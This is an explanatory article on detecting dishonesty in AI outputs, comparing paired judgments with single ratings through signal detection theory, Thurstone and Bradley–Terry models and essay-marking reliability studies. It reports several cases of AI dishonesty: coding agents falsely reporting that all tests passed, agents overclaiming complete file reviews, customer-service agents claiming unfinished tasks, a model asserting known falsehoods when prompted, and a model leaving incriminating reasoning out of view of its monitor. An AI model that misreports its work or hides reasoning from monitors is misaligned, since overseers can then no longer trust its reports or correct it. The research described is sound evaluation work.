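# Paired comparison and absolute rating for detecting dishonesty in AI outputs

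## What is the difference between comparing AI responses and rating them one at a time?

Researchers who check AI systems for honesty collect judgments in two formats. In an absolute rating, an evaluator (a person or a model) looks at one response on its own and gives it a verdict or a score. In a paired comparison, the evaluator sees two responses together and decides which is more honest. Both formats are older than AI, and developers now use both to test and train language models.

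Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer, finishes a job and runs forty tests, two of which fail. The agent reads the output and knows about the failures, but writes to the developer, "All tests passed." An evaluator who sees only this report can either flag it as dishonest or let it through, or can score it from 1 (plainly dishonest) to 7 (plainly honest). The report looks ordinary, so without the test log the evaluator has little reason to score it below 6.

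A second report on the same job might read, "38 of 40 tests passed. Two payment tests still fail." The two reports contradict each other, so an evaluator who sees both knows which claim to check. Even if the evaluator can't check it, the report that admits failures seems more likely to be true, because an agent has little to gain from inventing them. A small sample in *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, is consistent with this. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

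The comparison still doesn't show whether either report is honest. If the alternative had been "All tests passed, and I checked each one by hand", a rater might well have judged the original more honest, even though it was false.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports with the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done", but it had pushed to a different place from the one the user needed. The annotators checked only whether the records supported each claim. Dishonesty also depends on whether the agent knew better, which they did not assess.

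### What counts as dishonest

A response is dishonest if the model produces it to make the reader believe a claim that the model represents as false. "Represents" is a cautious substitute for "believes". It means that the information the model holds, or the answers it gives elsewhere, contradict that claim.

On the traditional philosophical definition, to lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by saying his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief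 and it intends the receiver to accept the statement. It is inaccurate when the belief itself is false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instead uses incentive to distinguish lies from hallucinations. A wrong answer to a plain question is a hallucination, while a wrong answer from a model that knows the right one and has a reason to hide it is a lie.

The same three words from the coding agent can therefore deserve quite different labels.

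| What happened before the agent wrote "All tests passed" | What the report is |
|---|---|
| The agent read the two failures and wanted the developer to think there were none | Dishonest |
| The agent misread the output and took the failures for passes | An honest mistake |
| The agent never ran the tests and guessed | Ignorance, and dishonest if the agent wants the developer to think it checked |
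| All forty tests passed, but the sentence sits at the end of two rambling pages | Honest, and poor work |

Dishonesty also includes more than lying. Suppose that the agent writes only "38 tests passed" so that the developer will assume there were only 38 tests. The statement is true, so the traditional definition does not count it as a lie, but it is dishonest because it is meant to create a false belief. Researchers differ on whether to count such cases. Ren and colleagues restrict their test to explicit falsehoods. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, include omissions. They asked agents to review sets of files and looked at the runs in which an agent had not opened every file. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, left the gap unmentioned in 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining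 fifth. Their criterion deliberately involves no inference about intent, so the first two figures are rates of misleading reports, an unknown share of which are dishonest.

Some cases fall between dishonesty and carelessness. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 surprisingly often stated answers confidently when it was unsure of them. This is dishonest if the model meant to convey certainty it lacked, but careless if the confident tone was just habit. Claude Mythos 5.1 is a clearer case of dishonesty. Anthropic reported that it complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false.

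A reader cannot tell the first three rows of the table apart from the response alone, because its text is the same in all three. A log helps by showing that two tests failed and that the output was in front of the agent, but it does not show how the agent interpreted that output. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labeling a response as strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may sometimes be no settled answer. In one of their examples, a prompt casts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard who must hide a security breach from the US president. The model gives false assurances, but it also narrates its own ramrod posture, as if it were writing fiction. In another, a prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini maintains this so firmly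 that the researchers think the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case the false statement is sincere.

An evaluator who has only the text can judge only whether a response looks dishonest, but researchers can partly get around this. Ren and colleagues ask the model the same question in a neutral setting and treat a consistent answer as its belief. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and calls a response deceptive only if it finds evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. The monitor counts ordinary errors and unclear cases as not deceptive, so it will miss some dishonesty but make fewer false accusations.

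### Who does the judging

Evaluators may be people, such as paid annotators, experts, or the developer who asked for the work. They may also be AI judges, which are language models given a response, instructions on what to decide, and sometimes records. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, each agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened, but not the full transcript.

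A reward model is an evaluator that developers train on earlier human or AI judgments. It then scores responses while another model trains. Reward models mix the two formats. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have trained them on human preferences between responses, yet the finished model gives a number to one response at a time. It has no separate instruction to look for dishonesty. If the people who supplied the preferences liked confident reports, confidence raises the score.

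### The variants of each format

The simplest absolute rating is a binary flag, dishonest or not. A graded scale measures degree. For example, Tripathi and colleagues had AI judges score single responses from 1 to 7 on how well they followed formatting instructions. A checklist splits the question into parts. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the work records, looking for problems such as misreported test results and overstated success. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same underlying model caught 60% when given the same records and only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

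A checklist does not always help much. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that said they had finished a task when the database showed they had not. He gave five AI judges, all now older models, a checklist of five completion criteria. The best judge did no better with the checklist than with a plain yes-or-no question.

The strictest form of comparison is forced choice, in which the evaluator must pick one of two responses. Other designs allow ties, as in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, where judges saw every pair in both orders because a judge's answer can depend on which response comes first. An evaluator can also rank several responses from most to least honest. A ranking of four responses gives the results of six paired comparisons, but it does not show whether the top response is honest.

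Scores can be used to rank responses, since a 6 is higher than a 3, but the ranking alone isn't enough to recover the scores. Within absolute rating, yes-or-no judgments and graded scores are more similar than they look. Advani combined each yes-or-no answer with the judge's stated confidence to get a graded score, and a researcher who has graded scores can choose any cutoff to turn them into yes-or-no flags.

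The wording of the question matters as much as the format. Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of deceptive answers and asked which one they would be more likely to follow, so the comparison measured persuasiveness. In 78% of comparisons, readers chose the answer the model had reported being more ready to defend.

### What the judgment is for

Evaluators may need to flag a single response as dishonest, choose the more honest of two responses, estimate how often a model is dishonest, or provide a training signal.

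Flagging an output requires rating it on a fixed scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all of the model's tool use in external deployment for misalignment. Such a monitor has to decide whether each piece of work needs attention, usually without a second version to compare it with.

Estimating a rate also requires a scale that stays fixed over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real past conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehavior per 100,000 turns. They froze the instructions to their AI graders beforehand so that the counts before and after release would be comparable. A list of winners from 100,000 pairs would not give such a rate unless the evaluators already knew how honest the alternatives were.

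Choosing between two responses requires knowing only which is better. The same is true of most preference training. The model has to learn that admitting two failures is better than hiding them, and adding ten points to every reward would not change what it learns. A ranking is a poor guide when all the candidates are dishonest, because one of them still ranks first.

Developers often judge which of two models is more honest by counting the flags each one receives, rather than by comparing their outputs directly. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that if an evaluator's error rates differ between two groups, the measured difference between them will be wrong, however high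 the evaluator's overall accuracy. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Part of the drop in flags could therefore mean that Astra's misbehavior was harder to detect, though the company's other alignment tests also favor Astra.

### Threshold, base rate, reliability and validity

An evaluator who gives a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold, the level of suspicion above which a response counts as dishonest. A lower threshold catches more dishonest responses but also flags more honest ones. Advani's figures for a simple word-pattern classifier illustrate this tradeoff. When it flagged the most suspicious 5% of conversations, it caught 51% of the false claims of success, and 72% of its flags were right. When it used the same suspicion scores but flagged 20% of conversations, it caught 89%, but only 31% of its flags were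 right. Forced choice removes this threshold because the evaluator only names the more suspicious of two responses. Allowing ties brings back a threshold, because the evaluator must decide how close two responses have to be to count as equal.

The base rate is the share of the responses under review that are dishonest, and it affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, and at that rate about nine in ten of the evaluator's flags would be correct. Williams and colleagues measured one misbehavior, a way of gaming the training signal, at 35 per 100,000 turns. At that rate the same evaluator would flag about 5,000 of every 100,000 turns, and about 32 of those flags would be correct. Anyone who treated the flagged share as the base rate would report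 5% instead of 0.035%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's two error rates on a set of human-labeled responses and using them to correct the flagged share. Low base rates also cause problems for comparisons, because nearly every random pair contains two honest responses and a forced choice still marks one of them as worse.

Reliability is how closely repeated judgments, or the judgments of different evaluators, agree. Validity is how well the judgments track the quality they are supposed to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly reliable but not valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this distinction in seven AI judges asked whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. When an edit changed only the claim's style, the judges kept their verdict 94.5%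 of the time. When an edit made the claim stronger or broader than the evidence allowed, they changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. The study tested overclaiming in single sentences, not dishonesty, but a judge that misses the removal of "may" from a claim would probably struggle to notice when an agent leaves out its doubts.

Evaluators can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Advani's five judges read conversations in which the agent had failed, and had to say whether the task was complete. Some agents claimed success and others admitted the failure. All five judges, under each of five prompts, tended to give higher failure scores to the agents that admitted failure. When a false claim of success was paired with an admitted failure, the false claim got the higher failure score only 18% to 30% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Adding a sixth judge of the same kind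 would probably have increased the agreement without correcting the error.

Majority voting does not correct errors that the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

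## How much accuracy should a comparison add in theory?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of decisions made from noisy evidence. It predicts the gain in accuracy from comparison for an idealized evaluator who gets the same evidence from a response whether it appears alone or in a pair. If that evaluator judges single responses correctly 69% of the time, they should pick the dishonest response out of a pair 76% of the time. Rating the two responses separately and picking the one with the worse score also gives 76%, so showing them side by side adds accuracy beyond that only if it changes the evidence or how the evaluator uses it.

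### One response or two

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the standard model, in which the observer combines all the evidence into a single number. This number varies from one occasion to the next even when the situation is the same. In an honesty check, it is the observer's level of suspicion. An odd phrase may make an honest report look suspicious, and a dishonest report may look fine.

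In the equal-variance version, the suspicion levels of honest and dishonest responses form two bell curves of the same width, with the dishonest curve centered on a higher level. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the honest average to 0 and the standard deviation (the width of each curve) to 1. The dishonest average is then d′, the evaluator's sensitivity. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84.1%.

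Accuracy on single responses follows in three steps:

1. The evaluator flags every response whose suspicion exceeds a threshold c. This clears a share Φ(c) of the honest responses and catches a share Φ(d′ − c) of the dishonest ones.
2. If half the responses are dishonest and both kinds of error cost the same, the best threshold is where the curves cross, at c = d′/2.
3. Both shares then equal Φ(d′/2), so the overall accuracy is also Φ(d′/2).

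Researchers can calculate d′ from verdicts. In Landy's example, an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without one, which gives a d′ of about 1.17.

In a paired comparison, the evaluator sees one honest and one dishonest response and must say which is dishonest. The best strategy is to pick the more suspicious one. The dishonest response's suspicion level exceeds the honest one's by d′ on average. Each level has a variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The evaluator is right whenever the dishonest response seems more suspicious, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2).

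| Sensitivity (d′) | Verdict on one response, Φ(d′/2) | Forced choice, Φ(d′/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% |

Research on human lie detection finds a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.24, and at that level forced choice adds only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. It adds 6.9 points at d′ = 1 and 8.0 at d′ = 2. Accuracy rises because the evaluator has two pieces of evidence instead of one and knows that exactly one response is dishonest, not because the evaluator sees either response more clearly.

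### Why separate ratings do equally well

In this model, the accuracy of a forced choice between one dishonest and one honest response equals AUC. Both are the chance that a randomly drawn dishonest response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn honest one.

Forced-choice accuracy equals the area under the curve that gives AUC its name. The curve plots the share of dishonest responses caught on the vertical axis against the share of honest responses flagged on the horizontal axis, as the threshold falls from a level so high that the evaluator flags nothing. Each time the threshold passes a dishonest response, the curve takes a small step up. The strip to the right of that step is as wide as the share of honest responses that look less suspicious than this dishonest one. Adding up the areas of the strips gives the average of that share over all dishonest responses, which is the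 forced-choice accuracy. The argument doesn't assume that suspicion follows bell curves, or that those curves have equal widths.

It also explains why two separate ratings do just as well as a side-by-side comparison. If an evaluator gives one report a suspicion of 0.4 on Monday and another 1.3 on Tuesday, anyone can compare the numbers later and make the same choice.

The ratings do have to be graded. With yes-or-no flags at d′ = 1, the evaluator flags only the dishonest response in 47.8% of mixed pairs and only the honest one in 9.5%. In the remaining 42.7%, both responses get the same flag and the evaluator has to guess. Half of those guesses are right, which brings total accuracy back to 69.1%. An experiment in which forced choice beats yes-or-no verdicts by seven points may therefore show only that yes-or-no verdicts discard information. A fairer test would compare forced choice with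 graded ratings of the same pairs.

Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, tested the predicted link on memory data from 63 people. After studying 280 words, participants judged single words as old or new and also picked the old word out of pairs, using a six-point confidence scale for both. A model fitted only to the single-word ratings closely predicted the paired results. The estimated memory signals for old words varied about 1.5 times as much as those for new ones, but the area argument doesn't depend on equal variance. Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, also report strong support for this kind of model. Remembering a word is much simpler than judging whether a coding agent meant to mislead someone, so these results support the mathematics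 more than any particular figure for honesty.

### Where a real advantage could come from

A direct comparison can beat separate graded ratings if it reduces noise, removes a shifting threshold, or cancels noise that the two responses share.

Comparing two outputs might reduce noise because "Which is more suspicious?" is an easier question than "How suspicious is this?" In the coding agent example, the evaluator can also see what to check when two reports disagree about the tests. If the comparison cuts the noise in each suspicion level by 20%, forced-choice accuracy at d′ = 1 rises from 76.0% to 81.2%.

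A shifting threshold lowers accuracy on single responses. For example, an evaluator who has just read ten sloppy reports may be stricter with the eleventh. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, a paper on eyewitness identification, notes that a d′ calculated from yes-or-no verdicts mixes variation in the evidence with variation in the threshold. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* explains that threshold variation makes people respond less consistently to identical items, which leads researchers to underestimate people's sensitivity.

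Suppose the evaluator's strictness varies as much as the evidence does, which would be a large amount. At a true d′ of 1, accuracy on single verdicts falls from 69.1% to 63.8%. Separate graded ratings also become less accurate, because a 5 in the morning may mean the same as a 4 in the afternoon, and picking the worse-rated response is now right only 69.1% of the time. A direct comparison stays at 76.0%, because the same strictness applies to both responses.

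Forced choice can introduce its own bias, though. Landy notes that people often favor one position. If the evaluator at d′ = 1 adds one unit of suspicion to whichever response comes first, accuracy falls from 76.0% to 71.1%, averaged over both orders.

Shared noise is anything that raises or lowers the suspicion of both responses together. Let ρ be the correlation between the random parts of the two suspicion levels. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so here it is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ). The average difference is still d′, so forced-choice accuracy becomes

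Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))).

When ρ = 0, this is the same as the earlier formula. When ρ = 0.5, it reduces to Φ(d′), which gives an accuracy of 59.5% at d′ = 0.24, 84.1% at d′ = 1 and 97.7% at d′ = 2. A negative correlation lowers accuracy, to 71.8% at d′ = 1 when ρ = −0.5.

Separate ratings can achieve part of this gain. If both reports concern an obscure payment system that makes any report about it look suspicious, the same noise affects both ratings, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The evaluator has to see the responses together only to cancel noise from the moment of judging, such as a passing mood or a drifting standard. If a study tests paired comparisons within the same task against single ratings pooled across many tasks, a gain that came from matching the tasks could easily look like a gain from the comparison format.

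### Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and the missing zero

The correlation term is almost a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), proposed a way to turn comparisons of handwriting samples, children's drawings or weights into positions on a scale. In modern notation, his law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the scale positions of two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are how much impressions of each item vary, and r is the correlation between those variations. The share of comparisons that item 1 wins determines x₁₂; a share of 84.1%, for example, makes x₁₂ equal to 1. Setting σ₁ and σ₂ to 1 and solving for the share of comparisons that item 1 wins gives the formula for shared noise.

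Thurstone thought r could be positive, because a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both handwriting samples, or negative, because one unusually fine sample can make the other look worse. He expected this contrast to be slight for complex items such as handwriting, and suggested treating r as zero there. In his simplest version, Case V, r is zero and the σ's are equal, so the scale distance is x₁₂ times 1.4142, the same √2 as in forced choice.

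The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, which has a similar shape and is easier to calculate. If two responses have honesty scores s₁ and s₂, the chance that an evaluator picks the first as more honest is

1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

A lead of one point wins 73.1% of comparisons, and a lead of two points wins 88.1%.

In both models, the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a constant k to every score leaves that difference unchanged, because (s₁ + k) − (s₂ + k) = s₁ − s₂. Two responses with honesty scores of 6 and 5 therefore have the same choice probabilities as two with scores of −5 and −6. If responses above zero are honest and those below it are dishonest, both responses are honest in the first case and dishonest in the second, and no number of comparisons between them can distinguish the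 two cases.

Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary and set it by assigning zero to one specimen. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) requires the scores to add up to zero. This makes the solution unique but puts zero at the average of the items, and the average item may well be dishonest.

The problem also arises between groups of responses. Shah and colleagues note that the comparisons must link all the items, directly or through a chain, or the data cannot determine the scores. If an evaluator compares only reports on the same coding job, each job has its own separate scale, and the comparisons can't rule out that the best report on one job is less honest than the worst on another.

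### Random pairs when dishonesty is rare

Forced-choice formulas usually describe pairs with one honest and one dishonest response, but random pairs are seldom like that. If 5% of responses are dishonest, both responses are honest in 90.25% of random pairs (0.95²), exactly one is dishonest in 9.5%, and both are dishonest in 0.25%.

For example, an evaluator with d′ = 1 might have to mark one response as less honest in each of 10,000 random pairs, where 1,000 of the 20,000 responses are dishonest.

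| Type of pair | Number | What forced choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 9,025 | Marks an honest response every time |
| Mixed | 950 | Marks the dishonest response in about 722 |
| Both dishonest | 25 | Marks one response and lets the other through |

The evaluator catches 747 of the 1,000 dishonest responses but also marks 9,253 honest ones, so only 7.5% of the marks are right. Even a perfect evaluator would catch 975 and wrongly mark 9,025, which would raise that share only to 9.8%.

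Rating every response and flagging the 10,000 most suspicious would catch about 830 dishonest responses with the same sensitivity and the same number of flags. Ratings do better because the evaluator can flag both members of a pair or neither. The evaluator could also flag only the 1,000 most suspicious responses, of which about 230 (23%) would be dishonest.

Ratings still need a sensible threshold. At a 5% base rate and d′ = 1, the threshold that gives the fewest total errors is so high that the evaluator catches only about 7 of the 1,000 dishonest responses, which makes it almost useless despite being about 95% accurate. Landy's formula also weights errors by their severity. If missing a dishonest response is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to the midpoint between the two averages.

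People don't necessarily find that threshold. Landy reports that when one kind of case becomes more common, people usually adjust in the right direction but not far enough. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, changing the share of fakes moved the threshold but had no detectable effect on sensitivity. A low base rate may therefore change an evaluator's honesty verdicts without making the evaluator worse at telling honest responses from dishonest ones.

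People's confidence in a forced choice may also be misleading when both items in the pair are of the same kind. Jou, Flores and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of weak versus strong relational judgments on response bias*, gave people memory tests that included some pairs of old words and some pairs of new words. People were more confident about pairs of old words than about normal pairs, even though both old words were equally correct. They also took much longer over pairs of new words. Their confidence seems to have reflected how familiar the words were rather than how much they differed. If honesty judgments work similarly, an evaluator could feel sure about which of two dishonest responses is worse, and a researcher might mistake that confidence for evidence that the other response is honest.

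### What a liking for confident prose does

So far, suspicion has depended only on honesty and random noise. Suppose a confident tone also lowers the evaluator's suspicion by a fixed amount b. In the worst case, every dishonest response is confident and every honest one is hesitant. The gap between the average suspicion of dishonest and honest responses then shrinks from d′ to d′ − b, whether the evaluator sees one response or two.

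With d′ = 1 and b = 0.5, accuracy on single verdicts falls from 69.1% to 59.9%, even if the evaluator moves the threshold to the new midpoint. Forced-choice accuracy falls from 76.0% to 63.8% but remains higher than single-verdict accuracy. If both responses in a pair are equally confident, the bias cancels and forced-choice accuracy returns to 76.0%.

Comparison does extra harm only if it changes how the evaluator weighs the features. Seeing a crisp report beside a hesitant one might make tone more noticeable and raise b. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the paired format, forced-choice accuracy drops to 55.6%, below the 59.9% for single verdicts. The two formats are equally accurate if b rises to about 0.65. Experiments are needed to tell whether real evaluators shift their weights this much, and some have found such shifts.

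A bias larger than d′ makes the effective separation negative. The evaluator then tends to find dishonest responses less suspicious than honest ones, and forced choice makes it wrong more often. At an effective separation of −0.5, single verdicts are right 40.1% of the time and forced choices 36.2%. Advani's AI judges made this kind of error when judging task completion, tending to favor false claims of success over admitted failures. Asking them to compare the same conversations would help only if it made them weigh the evidence differently.

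### Does comparing reduce noise?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on seven tasks, with 100 online workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers, such as a person's age, or to say which of two items had the larger number. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted ties as half an error. This is close to the fair test described above, because it measures direct comparisons against separate graded judgments.

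The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues gives revised figures:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
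| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors on six of the seven tasks. For circles, the gap implies that separate scores carried roughly 1.6 times as much noise, if all the pairs were equally hard. The basic model predicts no gap, so comparing must have had an effect that the model leaves out. It may have reduced the noise in each impression or removed drift in how workers used the rating scale, but the figures don't show which.

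The advantage was large for circles and notes, which workers could see or hear, and small or absent for the two text tasks. Comparison reduced errors by only two points when workers counted spelling mistakes, and slightly increased them for taglines. Taglines and search results had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. None of the tasks involved dishonesty, but reading a report for signs of deception is probably more like checking text than judging the size of a circle.

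The speed advantage may also be much smaller per answer. The times are for whole tasks, and workers in the comparison version probably gave fewer answers because their questions were paired.

Lower noise doesn't settle which format is better, because a comparison yields only one of two answers while a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how accurately each format can recover the true scores of d items from the same budget of n judgments. They used the minimax risk, which is the error of the best possible method in the worst case. With scores, each item gets n/d judgments, and averaging them leaves a mean squared error per item of

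σ_c² d/n,

where σ_c is the noise in one score. For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, with noise σ_o, the 2014 paper proves that with enough judgments the error lies between

0.0008κ σ_o² d/n and (5/κ²) σ_o² d/n.

The factor κ depends on how widely the true scores are spread relative to the noise, and is at most 1/4. All three expressions contain d/n, so doubling the budget halves the error in the scoring formula and both limits in the comparison formula. The number of items or judgments therefore doesn't affect which format is better. That depends on the two noise levels and the spread of the scores, with comparison being better when its noise is low enough.

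The theorem gives only a very loose bound on what counts as "low enough". Even with κ at its maximum, σ_o must be less than about a ninth of σ_c for the theorem to guarantee that comparing wins, and σ_c must be less than about a seventieth of σ_o for it to guarantee that scoring wins. The circles' noise ratio of 1.6 is far inside the range where it guarantees neither. The error measure also covers only the items' positions relative to one another, so it does not penalize comparisons for the missing zero. For deciding which responses to flag, the error from the missing zero could matter more than the noise.

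Shah and colleagues also estimated scores from five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times for three tasks. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than numeric ratings for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and notes (0.444 against 0.508), but a slightly higher one for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons gave a better ranking on all three tasks. Their rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation, was 0.277 for spelling mistakes and 0.513 for notes, compared with 0.129 and 0.304 for numeric ratings.

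The distance result, 0.547 against 0.085, is less trustworthy. The 2014 paper reported a 46% scoring error for distances, and the 2015 paper changed it to 20% but kept the same rank correlation. A correlation near zero is much more consistent with a 46% error rate than with a 20% error rate.

The 2014 paper recommends trying both formats on a few items with known answers, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing between them. For honesty, those items would have to be responses for which researchers have separate evidence of what the model represented as true.

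## Are people more consistent when they compare than when they rate?

When a panel compares essays in pairs, the resulting ranking is usually very consistent, but much of that consistency comes from the large number of judgments. When researchers account for the time judges spend, ratings of single essays are usually about as consistent. Most of the evidence comes from school exams, where "better" means better written or better argued, and none of it measures dishonesty.

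### Is all judgment relative?

Thurstone's law doesn't cover ratings, so it can't establish that people are more reliable in paired comparisons than in direct ratings. *Comparative Separation* (2026) nevertheless credits the law with establishing this, and many other papers also treat the advantage of comparing as settled.

Experiments on absolute identification offer better evidence. In these, people see or hear one item at a time and try to name which member of a known set it is. The psychologist George Miller reviewed several of them in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch and rarely confused four, but they often confused five or more. However many tones the experimenters added, listeners' answers conveyed only about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to sorting tones perfectly into about six classes (2^2.5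 ≈ 5.7). Yet people can hear which of two tones is higher when the difference in pitch is far smaller than the spacing between those classes.

The limit of six for pitch may not apply to essays and work reports, which differ from one another in many ways. Miller noted that people can identify many more items when the items differ in several ways at once, which is how they recognize hundreds of faces. If the limit did apply to honesty, a 7-point scale would have more levels than an evaluator could use reliably.

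Another psychologist, Donald Laming, argued that there is no absolute judgment, because every judgment compares one thing with another. On this view, an evaluator who gives a report 3 out of 7 is comparing it with other reports they remember, and a paired comparison replaces those remembered reports with one they can read. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) points out that people who quote Laming usually leave out what he wrote next, that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people were better at comparing than at rating, but not good at either. He used his research to argue that exams should use only questions with objectively right answers.

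Essays also take longer to get through than tones. A listener can hear two tones in about a second, but a reader has to finish one essay before starting the next. By then the reader may be relying on a memory of the first essay, or on the kind of internal standard that comparing is supposed to make unnecessary. Two long work reports would pose the same problem.

### How comparisons become scores

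Education researchers use a method called comparative judgment. Each judge sees many pairs of essays and picks the better one in each pair, usually without a detailed mark scheme. Each essay appears in many pairs and is seen by several judges. Software then fits a model, normally Bradley–Terry, to all the choices and gives each essay a score. Each judge's harshness cancels out, as in any direct comparison.

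Researchers estimate the reliability of these scores in two ways. Scale separation reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays rather than error:

(SD² − MSE)/SD².

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, the reliability is .90. If the judges were equally precise but the scores were half as spread out, the variance would be 1 and the reliability would fall to .60. High reliability can therefore mean that the judges were careful, or just that the essays differed a lot.

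To calculate split-half reliability, researchers divide the judges at random into two groups, compute a set of scores from each group, and correlate the two sets. They repeat this with many random splits and take the mean or median correlation. This shows more directly whether a different panel would have produced the same ranking. It underestimates the reliability of the full panel, because each group supplies only half the data. A standard correction turns a correlation of ρ into 2ρ/(1 + ρ), so .79 becomes .88.

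Reported reliabilities are high. According to *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Steedle and Ferrara's overview of 16 exercises found scale separation reliabilities from .73 to .99. For *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) obtained the original data from 101 judging sessions, about three quarters of them in education, and recalculated scale separation and split-half reliability. The medians were .91 and .79 respectively. On scale separation, 95% of sessions passed the customary standard of .70, but only 67% did on split-half reliability. In one session with nine novice judges, scale separation was .76 but split-half reliability was only .26. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a scale separation of at least .8.

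Reaching these levels of reliability takes many comparisons. An earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments, also described by Kinnear and colleagues, found that each item must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of .70, and in 26 to 37 for .90. Since each comparison covers two items, 1,000 essays would need 13,000 to 18,500 comparisons for a reliability of .90.

Extra comparisons don't help much if the judges want different things. When members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below .8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons, probably because tastes differ. Judgments of honesty should depend less on taste, but evaluators who disagree about whether a misleading omission counts as dishonest would cause a similar problem.

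### Head-to-head tests on exam answers

High reliability in these exercises doesn't show that comparing is better than rating. An ordinary exam essay gets one mark from one examiner, while an essay in a comparative exercise may get twenty judgments from a dozen people. A fair test has to give both methods the same number of judgments or, better, the same amount of judging time.

Holmes, Black and Morin ran such a test in *Rank ordering versus marking*, part of the 2017 studies of marking by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. They used 60 answers to each of three history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners ranked all the answers, with a few example answers as reference points, and also compared random pairs online. In a parallel study, six to eight examiners had marked the same answers in the usual way.

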